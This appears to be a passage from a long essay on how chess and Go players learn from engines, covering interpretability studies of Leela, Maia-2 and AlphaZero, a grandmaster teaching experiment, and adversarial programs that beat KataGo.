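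Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases Leela's final choice was a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that improved Stockfish 8's terms for safety and attack. The early and middle layers favoured attack, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

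They then calculated the direction in the activations that makes Leela pay more attention to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, about 6,200. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the share that Leela solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. Pushes in random directions had much less effect. This is good evidence that something close to the human idea of a threat affects Leela's moves.

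It is weaker evidence that Leela had found these solutions and rejected them in favor of safer moves. With the same push, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which suggests that the push made it more aggressive in general. Puzzles reward aggression because each has a winning move, often a sacrifice. The gain in ordinary positions, where most sacrifices are bad, could be smaller or negative.

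The network makes these errors when it runs without search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, its most visited move was correct in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. A player who lets Leela search for long enough would usually see the sacrifice on the screen. An explanation based only on the network's activations could leave out the calculation that led Leela to choose a different move.

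### Concepts that stay present while the moves get worse

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, distinguished more directly between the information a network contains and the information it uses. They studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play, including mistakes. A user can change the rating while keeping the position and the network the same. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating but found the best move at higher ones.

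Probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, had an average accuracy of about 96 per cent. Accuracy hardly varied with the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. So at a beginner's rating the activations still showed that a piece was under attack, though Maia-2 then chose a move that did not address the threat.

The researchers then tried to recover the better moves. In one experiment, they amplified the internal features most closely associated with a concept. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent. Amplifying random features raised it to 16.3 per cent. The probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average.

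In the other experiment, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move, separately for each of 71 concepts. The best-move rate at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8 per cent. This result is more impressive, but it tests less directly whether the network uses the concepts, because the new layer learned from the correct answers. It shows that the activations held enough information for a better choice, but not how the original network chooses. On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original at every rating level above the lowest.

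Jiao and colleagues use only concepts that describe the pieces currently on the board, and leave plans over several moves and long-term judgements to future work. Many of the engine moves that professionals find hardest to explain depend on such plans and judgements.

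## Teaching AlphaZero's own concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied the plans that probes leave out. They searched AlphaZero's network, without defining the ideas in advance, for ideas that make it choose one sequence of moves over another. They kept the ideas that seemed learnable and unfamiliar to people, then tried to teach them to four of the strongest chess players in the world.

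Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps somebody solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept inside the network as a concept vector, which has one weight for each activation in a layer. As with the probes that McGrath and colleagues fitted, the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a position shows the concept. McGrath and colleagues used rules written by people to label the examples for their probes, but Schut and colleagues had no labels and needed another source of examples.

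### From a rejected line to a concept vector

The researchers used AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line for each position and many others that it rates lower or visits less. They reasoned that the preferred line may bring about something desirable, such as more active pieces, or avoid something undesirable, such as losing a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary if two lines are about equally good, so they ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

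For the remaining pairs, they looked for the concept vector **v** that solves

$$\min_{\mathbf v}\ \lVert \mathbf v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf v\cdot \mathbf z_t^{+} \ \ge\ \mathbf v\cdot \mathbf z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

Here z_t⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the line AlphaZero chose, z_t⁻ is the list at the same point in the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. If the plan avoids something, the inequality is reversed. The solver minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values. As with the probes, keeping this sum small sets most of the weights to zero, which is how the researchers try to exclude irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

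Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution. A vector of zeros gives both lines a score of zero and meets every condition, so a working version has to require the chosen line to win by some margin. As an invented example with a margin of 1, suppose that a layer has three activations and each line is two moves long:

| Position | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
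| After move 1 | 3.0, 0.4, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.4, 2.0 | 2.0, 0, −1.0 |
| After move 2 | 2.8, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 2.4, 1.0, 1.0 |

The best vector is (0.5, 0, 0). It gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and 1.4, and the rejected line scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The second activation separates the lines only after move 2, and the third points in opposite directions at the two moves, so both get a weight of zero.

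Many vectors can fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added lines that branch off from the chosen one a move later, two moves later and so on, stopping five moves before its end. They required the chosen line to score higher than all of them. They hoped this would reduce noise and make it less likely that a vector blended several ideas.

Even so, a vector that fits is easy to find. One layer the researchers used has 16,384 activations. If the chosen line is ten moves long and rejected lines branch off from it at five points, there are at most about fifty conditions. With so many more weights than conditions, some vector will almost always meet them all, even if AlphaZero had no single reason for its choice. Finding a vector is therefore weak evidence that an idea lies behind the choice. The method depends heavily on how the researchers chose where to look and which vectors to discard.

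### Where they looked

To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. For each layer, they counted the independent directions that the activations covered. This number is called the rank. At layer 19, the last in the network's main body, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. At layer 23, which leads to the move priors, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. Two layers in between showed almost no difference, so the researchers searched layers 19 and 23. The raw positions had nearly the same rank in both sets, which suggests that the extra directions do not come simply from a wider variety of boards in AlphaZero's games.

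The researchers call rank only a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, because it counts every independent direction equally, whether it corresponds to a deep idea or to a habit of AlphaZero's that is useless to anyone else. Work on another chess network gives some support for searching the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that methods for reading human concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in deeper ones. Guessing would be right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question. The deeper layers may hold ideas foreign to people, or familiar ideas in a form that these methods can't read.

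The researchers also wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. They therefore compared two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, and took positions from its games where the two disagreed about the best move. Both versions were far stronger than any human, and the better one had an expected score of about 61 per cent against the other, so they differed only on fine points.

### Keeping concepts that a weaker network could learn

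The first filter asked whether another player could learn the concept, and that player was an earlier copy of AlphaZero. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that showed it, then picked the most recent copy whose favourite move agreed with the finished network's in fewer than a fifth of them. This student understood chess but apparently not the concept. It trained on some of the positions by reducing

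$$\text{loss} = \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\ \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where π is the list of priors that a network gives the legal moves in position x. The KL divergence measures how far apart two such lists are, and equals zero when they are identical. After training, the researchers gave the student positions it had not seen and counted how often it now agreed with the teacher's first choice.

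To test whether any positions from a stronger player would help as much, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than those trained on a concept's positions, who needed only fifty passes through a small set to reach a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

Students trained on a concept also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did. The concept positions were evidently good training material in general, and some of what they taught had little to do with the concept itself. The same could easily be true for people who study them.

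### Keeping concepts that human games express badly

The teachability stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the rest, the researchers calculated a novelty score:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors u^h are directions that summarise the activations from human games, and u^a are the corresponding directions from AlphaZero's games. The first term is the smallest error possible when rebuilding the concept vector from k human directions, and the second is the smallest error possible with k of AlphaZero's. If the errors are 0.40 and 0.35, the score is 0.05, and AlphaZero's games express the concept slightly better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was above zero for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent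 of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

A positive score means that positions from grandmasters' games express the idea less well than positions from AlphaZero's. Grandmasters may not know the idea, or they may know it and avoid the positions where it applies, as Kasparov avoided the Marshall Attack. The concept vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably biases the comparison in AlphaZero's favour.

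Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective. A concept can resemble a familiar idea, such as giving up material for long-term activity, and still be new in the positions where it works. They preferred to calculate novelty because they had no written descriptions of the concepts for a chess player to judge.

### Choosing the puzzles

The researchers then turned each concept vector, which is a list of weights, into chess puzzles that a person could study. They ran AlphaZero's search on many positions and kept a position as a prototype, or typical example, if the chosen line scored higher on the concept vector than a rejected line at every step. Each puzzle consisted of a prototype and AlphaZero's solution.

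In one example, White has a queen and two rooks aimed at a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

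A position can pass the prototype test by accident. A vector unrelated to the position might still have a 50% chance of favouring the chosen line at each step. If the steps were independent, it would favour the line at all ten steps in about one in a thousand positions (0.5¹⁰). In practice this would happen more often, because consecutive positions in a line are very similar. In a large collection, some of the puzzles for a concept may therefore have nothing in common with the others.

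### The test with four grandmasters

The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held some kind of world title, though Gukesh won his after the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in October 2023. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's training games for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one player knew its style well.

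Each player worked on three or four concepts that no other player received, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player proposed a move in each position and wrote down their thoughts.
2. The player saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's lines of play.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, without AlphaZero's lines.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, so neither set should have been systematically easier. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concept was. They counted a puzzle as solved when the player's answer matched AlphaZero's solution.

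| Grandmaster | Concepts | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which is what seven out of sixteen would produce. They don't say which grandmaster is which. They report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts positions shown a second time, and the number of different positions was 24 to 31.

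### The bishop move to g5

In one puzzle from the first phase, White is choosing a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and it retreats to e3. This is the same position the grandmaster reached, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

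AlphaZero's line continues 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. Black has castled behind weakened pawns, and White has exchanged knights and captured a pawn with the queen. Black's last move uncovers a bishop's attack on that queen, and most players would now look for a safe square for it. AlphaZero instead takes the knight with 13.hxg4 and gives up the queen after 13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4. By the usual count, White has traded nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six, plus the pawn captured earlier. White then continues developing. White is better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the black king vulnerable, but would be losing if that pawn were on h7.

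The reason for 9.Bg5 can be explained in ordinary chess terms. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players have long known it can help to provoke a weakness before retreating. They consider what the weakness makes possible to be the new part. Players normally sacrifice a queen for checkmate or a quick return, but AlphaZero does it for neither reason. The Lichess post gives a simpler reason for the move. After 9.Be3 Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn two squares, which is less effective if the h-pawn is already on h6.

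The post's author doubts that the grandmaster lacked a concept. People often spot a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss an important later move or cannot weigh the idea against others. In this puzzle, the whole plan depends on judging the position after a queen sacrifice five moves away, so AlphaZero may just have calculated better.

That explains this particular miss convincingly, but it explains the overall gain less well, since studying a dozen puzzles doesn't improve anyone's calculation much. Still, the solutions could have taught the players to keep calculating past the point where they would normally stop, for instance after losing the queen. Researchers could separate errors of calculation from errors of judgment by showing players the position after move 14 and asking who stands better. A player who answers correctly but doesn't find 9.Bg5 had trouble calculating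 as far as that position, not judging it.

### What the grandmasters said

A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster notes that the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects White's pawn on f4, and stands well if White later advances a pawn to b4. The grandmaster calls that advance "not natural". White's king is on b1, so advancing the pawn exposes the king, and Black's queen captures the pawn with check. AlphaZero moves its king into the corner, later gives up a knight as well, and ends with the better position.

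This grandmaster could explain the move after seeing the line, and could say which part of it clashed with normal principles. In other comments, players called ideas "clever" and "something new". One found the positions "very complicated", and another said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

All these comments concern single moves and plans. No grandmaster quoted in the 2025 article says what the puzzles for a concept have in common, and the researchers struggle to say it too. They write that the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 seems to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the position of the pieces. That description would fit a large share of good chess. They concede that it is not immediately clear what the two examples share.

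To help interpret the concept, they also calculated how it relates to concepts that people have named, and drew the results as a graph. The concept has a positive link to White's control of space, which they relate to plans that gain space. The link from space back to the concept is negative, which they explain by saying that gaining space is easier for a player who starts with little. An explanation that fits a positive link and a negative one equally well isn't much use to a chess player. The player who studied this concept still improved, solving two of its four puzzles after solving none before.

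### How solid the gain is

Schut and colleagues report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after study, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the standard error describes the variation between concepts, 0.12 seems too low. The average corresponds to a total gain of eleven puzzles across the thirteen concepts, and with eight rises and two falls, all in whole numbers, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the average would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so scores probably did rise, but this is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

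Much of the rise comes from the first grandmaster, who solved no puzzles before studying and so could not do worse afterward. The other three together solved 13 of 40 puzzles before studying and 19 of 39 after. If studying made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in seven. All four grandmasters improved, but that would happen one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to improve or not.

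The study had no control group. No grandmaster solved a second set of puzzles without studying the first, or studied unrelated AlphaZero positions instead. The gain therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed between the phases, such as practice with this type of puzzle or a better sense of what the researchers wanted.

Schut and colleagues themselves raise the most serious possibility, that the solutions primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each position has three plausible moves and a player's first instinct matches AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time, the average score before study. A player who learned only to distrust that instinct, and picked one of the other two moves at random, would be right 37.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.5). That would account for more than half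 of the rise to 47 per cent, even if the player had learned nothing about the concepts.

The researchers reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible for puzzles in general. But these players had just learned that AlphaZero will decline an attack on the king to regroup, or give up a queen without a quick return, and knowing that such answers count as correct would help anyone. Kramnik may have known this before he began. If so, he had less to gain from priming, but the scores are anonymous, so nobody can check.

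The study lacked a simple control, though the researchers had already used a version of it on their student networks. In the last phase, each grandmaster could have solved new puzzles both for the concepts they had studied and for concepts that only another player had studied. Improving mainly on their own concepts would mean they had learned those ideas, while improving equally on both would mean they had learned AlphaZero's general style. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 25 against 47 per cent, the researchers would have needed roughly 70 puzzles of each kind, or about 35 per grandmaster instead of the 12 to 15 they solved. That is a lot of work for people with tournaments to play, but possible.

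*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used stricter controls with simpler material. It taught two basic tactics, forks and pins, through chess puzzles in which the program recommended a move. One group got no explanation, one got a placebo explanation with no useful content, and one got an explanation they could act on. A placebo for the grandmasters might have been AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles with no common concept, presented in the same way.

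### Explanation or guided imitation

Schut and colleagues taught by example to avoid the errors that a generated description might introduce. Chess coaches similarly set batches of puzzles on one theme, but a coach usually tells the pupil the theme, or can when asked. Michie and Hayes-Michie also started from examples, but used them to derive rules that a person could read.

The lack of a name doesn't show that the players were only imitating AlphaZero. Many strong players couldn't define the ideas they use every day, and in the third phase these players had to find moves in new positions without AlphaZero's help. But the test shows understanding of a particular concept only if the puzzles share one, and the only evidence that they do is that the same vector fits them. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero's choice, so a player who had learned to predict its moves without knowing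 why they work could score as well as one who understood them.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, developed a way to test a stated idea. They showed language models four positions that followed a good move and four that followed a weaker one. The models had to write a rule, in the form of a short program, that was true of the first four and false of the others. Press and Golubev then tested the rule on 24 new positions, including eight near misses in which the player had begun correctly but later lost the advantage. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy on any group of positions.

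Across eight language models, the average score was only 7.9 per cent. Many of the rules described coincidental features of the examples. One rule, from Anthropic's Fable 5, only checked that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which fitted every example and every near miss. Press and Golubev then had the models build a stock of general rules that hold more often in winning positions and choose from those. This raised the average to 23.5 per cent, so even the better method usually failed to find a rule that held up.

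The grandmasters also had just four examples of each concept before the final phase. They know far more chess than these models and had AlphaZero's lines to study, but they saw no near misses, meaning positions where the concept seems to apply but doesn't. Four positive examples can fit many different ideas, and near misses show a student where an idea stops working. A follow-up could include positions where 9.Bg5 looks just as tempting but is wrong.

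Press and Golubev also asked fifteen titled players, mostly FIDE Masters, to choose between two rules, one from each method. They preferred the new method's rule in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.5 to 70.9, which includes an even split. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. The study measured which reason players found convincing and didn't require them to learn anything. Press and Golubev add that a good score doesn't mean a rule matches the engine's internal reasons. Schut and colleagues' vectors, by contrast, come from inside AlphaZero but can't be reliably put into words.

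### What the researchers left open, and later work

Schut and colleagues call their human test preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept. Their method finds only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can express, and it looks for one concept per plan, although a plan may combine several. The players had a fixed amount of time, and the researchers think more time might have produced deeper insights. The study includes no later test of whether the players retained what they had learned or used it in tournaments. They might have had good reason not to use it there, because AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while a person can also win by exploiting an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time.

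One of the researchers' suggestions is to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that they can find out why the natural move fails. This fits the evidence from Go particularly well. Korean professionals improved little while they could only study AlphaGo's games, and much more once they could query Leela Zero themselves. The grandmasters' situation was closer to studying AlphaGo's games, since they saw a few selected lines and could not ask about others.

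Later researchers have mostly extended the search for concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) compares chosen and rejected lines in Leela Chess Zero. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild Leela's activations from a small number of features. The training encourages features that differ between the better line and the worse one, and the study sorts these features into types. Because Leela's network is public, researchers outside DeepMind can use this method to do the first half of Schut and colleagues' work, the search for concepts.

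The human half would be easier to repeat because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles, though they withheld the players' individual answers for privacy. Anyone who can recruit grandmasters could run the test again with a control group. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a replication or retested the original four players to see whether they still find these moves.

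## Where trust based on results breaks down

Schut and colleagues marked a grandmaster's answer right when it matched AlphaZero's. Professionals also assume the engine is right when they memorise KataGo's openings, with good reason, since these engines beat the best human players. But in November 2022 researchers published a program that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though it lost to human amateurs.

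### How a bad player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo learns by playing against itself, but the attacking program learned by playing against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see what it would play, but had no access to the network's weights.

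The attacker first succeeded by exploiting how a game of Go ends. The game stops when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo trained with, any stone still on the board counts as alive. Two humans would agree that a few stray stones in enemy territory were dead. The attacker scattered such stones, and KataGo, playing without search, passed before capturing them and lost on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of these games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

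A Go player could fairly dismiss this as a scoring quirk, so Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost its next thousand games, and the researchers trained another one.

Training the new attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. If KataGo's ring of stones runs out of empty neighbouring points, the attacker captures all of it at once. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows a game in which KataGo has many chances to save the ring and takes none of them. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture,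 often by only one move.

More search helped KataGo less than one would expect:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a good home computer takes more than an hour per move.

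The attacker is not a strong Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another.

These results are compatible with KataGo's record. If an engine lost 0.3 per cent of its games against professionals, it would win a thousand in a row only about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So a user who sees such a streak can be fairly sure that the engine almost never loses games like those. But a record against professionals covers only the positions that arise when both sides try to play well. The attacker steers for positions that KataGo handles badly, and a user can't learn about those from any number of ordinary wins.

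### An amateur learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's game records and then played the attack himself, without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his results. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the Go server KGS. In the other game he captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat this bot after giving it nine handicap stones, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

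The Financial Times reported the story in 2023, and Engadget repeated its report in *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Other players have since used the same attack to beat several more programs, including FineArt, which its owner has never released.

Shin Jin-seo received two handicap stones from KataGo in 2026, and some analysts had thought he might need six, according to The Korea Times. Pelrine gave KataGo nine. This doesn't show that Pelrine is the better player, because Shin had to play well across the whole board, while Pelrine needed only one kind of position in which KataGo goes wrong, and he knew how to create it.

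His wins over Leela Zero matter to anyone who checks one engine against another. Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program only against KataGo, yet it beat Leela Zero in 6.1 per cent of games and ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, in 3.5 per cent. A player as weak as the attacking program should not win any. The engines learned in much the same way and share a fault, so a player who gets the same answer from two of them learns less than she would from two independent advisers.

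### Three kinds of repair

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, responded quickly. From December 2022, the volunteers who train it started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the encirclement was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the repaired KataGo, the attacker began to win again with a slightly different encirclement.

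Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair on later networks and added two of their own. The first was nine rounds of training. In each, an attacker learned to beat the current KataGo, and KataGo then played 18 per cent of its practice games against that attacker. The second was a different type of network. Most Go programs use a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on large groups, so Tseng and colleagues built a program with a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

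| Network under attack | Repair | Visits per move | Won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from later attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
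| KataGo after nine rounds | Arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | New design | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work.

All the attacks in the table capture a ring. The rings differ in size and shape and in the group inside them, but a human defends against all of them in much the same way. KataGo learned to save the rings it had practised on but kept losing others. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives the opponent two stones for no reason, then cannot recapture because the move would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker won 91 per cent of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but wins less often when KataGo searches more.

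After the arms race, the repaired KataGo lost only a few games in a hundred to attackers it had already met. One newly trained attacker beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Self-play is the cause of the weakness they suspect most, because a program that meets only copies of itself has little reason to explore odd positions.

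Nobody has announced a fix since. The news page of KataGo's training project lists strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the notes for KataGo 1.16.5, released in May, add experimental support for training transformers. Neither mentions rings, but that is weak evidence, since developers don't list every weakness in their release notes. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a newly trained attacker. Judging by past results, the networks would probably resist the published attacks but lose to new ones.

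### Fortresses in chess

Chess engines have a milder fault of this type. They can misjudge a fortress, a position in which one side is far behind in material but has set up its pieces so that the other side can never make progress. In 2017 the Penrose Institute publicised an extreme example. White has a king and four pawns, and Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. By the usual count Black is ahead by the equivalent of 29 pawns, and engines of the time rated the position as winning for Black.

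The position is a draw. Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of locked pawns and have no legal moves. Black's three bishops all move on dark squares, so White can keep moving the king between light squares, where they can't attack it, and claim a draw after fifty moves. White's pawns could take either rook, but White leaves them alone because a capture would open the wall. A beginner can follow this reasoning, but an engine using ordinary search would have to look a hundred single moves ahead to reach the draw, and until then it would count Black's large advantage in material.

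That position was composed, and a player can get three bishops on the same colour only by promoting pawns. A much simpler case occurs in ordinary games. White has a bishop and one pawn on the edge of the board, and the bishop cannot reach squares of the promotion square's colour. If Black's king gets to that corner, White can never drive it out, even though White's extra material is worth about four pawns. Programmers long ago wrote this case into their engines by hand, and endgame tables now give exact results for every position with up to seven pieces. In the announcement of Stockfish 18, the developers claim that it beats any human even on old hardware and searches more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, but that speed helps only if the search can reach the draw.

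Experienced chess players can test for a fortress by playing the engine's line forward and watching the evaluation. It climbs as a real win gets closer but stays about the same in a fortress. The players' own judgement isn't perfect either, as Thompson's table for two bishops against a knight showed.

Misjudging a fortress in chess also does less harm than misjudging a ring of stones in Go. An engine that trades pieces into a fortress turns a win into a draw, whereas KataGo went from near-certain victory to defeat.

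### Why years of expert use missed the rings

KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and amateurs all over the world studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Users had found other faults in Go programs by then. Early neural-network programs misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and Wu gave KataGo a special input that marks stones caught in one. Ladders come up often, so anyone who used those early programs would soon see the mistake.

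The right kind of ring almost never comes up in Go because one player has to play badly for it to form. That player lets the opponent surround a small group, then spends many moves enclosing the surrounding stones from outside while losing on the rest of the board. A professional has no reason to do this against a human, who would see the danger and save the ring.

If a position with a dangerous ring arose in a player's study, KataGo would show 99 per cent for the side about to lose the ring. A sensible player with a 1 per cent chance would resign, and one reviewing the game would accept the number and move on to another position. If she distrusted it, she would probably run a longer search, which helps little, as the table above shows. Players usually check an engine by comparing its first answer with its answer a few moves later, but here the later answers stay wrong until the capture.

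Lee Sedol's win with move 78 had already warned players that a superhuman program can collapse. But later engines answered that move correctly, so players had every reason to think that more training removes such faults. Experts also use KataGo to prepare for human opponents, and a trick that works only on programs wins no prize money. After months of study, Shin told reporters that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", in that it takes no desperate risks when behind. He was describing how to play a good game against it, which was his job.

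Finding the rings took a lot of computing time and people who wanted KataGo to fail. Once the rings were known, a strong amateur could learn the method from game records.

None of this gives a professional much reason to change her openings. KataGo's corner sequences contain no rings of stones, and the moves it recommends in ordinary positions have held up in thousands of tournament games.

### What the two games supply

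The advice has held up in those games because chess and Go make advice easy to test. Most findings about how players adopt it depend on some feature of the two games.

Because the rules of chess and Go are fixed, a good move in 2017 is still good in 2026. The professionals who worked out why the early 3-3 invasion succeeds could therefore keep using their explanation. Fixed rules also make Thompson's endgame tables exact, and Michie's group needed those tables to grade Roycroft's moves. The attacks on KataGo show how much can depend on the wording of a rule. One exploited the rule for scoring stray stones, and another exploited the ban on repeating a position.

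Both players and the engine have full information about the position, so when KataGo's evaluation differs from a professional's, the difference can only be one of judgement. Shin, Kim and colleagues relied on this when they used KataGo to grade professionals' moves. In a game with hidden cards, a move that an engine rated as bad might have been right given what the player knew.

Every game of chess or Go ends in a result that nobody disputes. Commentators would have had little reason to reconsider move 37 without AlphaGo's match wins. The win rate a Go engine shows also depends on clear results, because its value network learns from who won.

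A player can go back to any position and try something else, as Nate Morse did with his half-point exchange. The gains that Korean professionals made after Leela Zero's release probably depended on being able to do this.

The comparison of players before and after Leela and the discovery of the rings both depended on engines that anybody can run. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that they could play against for months. No outsider could have searched AlphaGo for weaknesses in the same way.

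A professional who plays an engine's move without understanding it risks only one game and some prize money, which is why so many could play the 3-3 invasion first and find the reason afterwards.

Rivals punish players who ignore good moves. This probably helps explain why Go professionals converged on a few corner patterns after 2017, since those who kept to the old ones lost a little in the corner each time. But rivals can punish only the errors they know about. Professional Go players all used engines with the same blind spot, so competition did not expose it.

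### From the board to a military plan

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), an American analyst's study of artificial intelligence in the Chinese armed forces, describes how Chinese military strategists interpreted AlphaGo's victory soon after the match. They concluded that a program could handle the kind of analysis and strategy that war demands, and might even see options that a human would miss. CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank that published the study, notes that Kania worked from open Chinese-language documents. These documents record what officers and military scholars were willing to argue in public, which may differ from what military staffs do.

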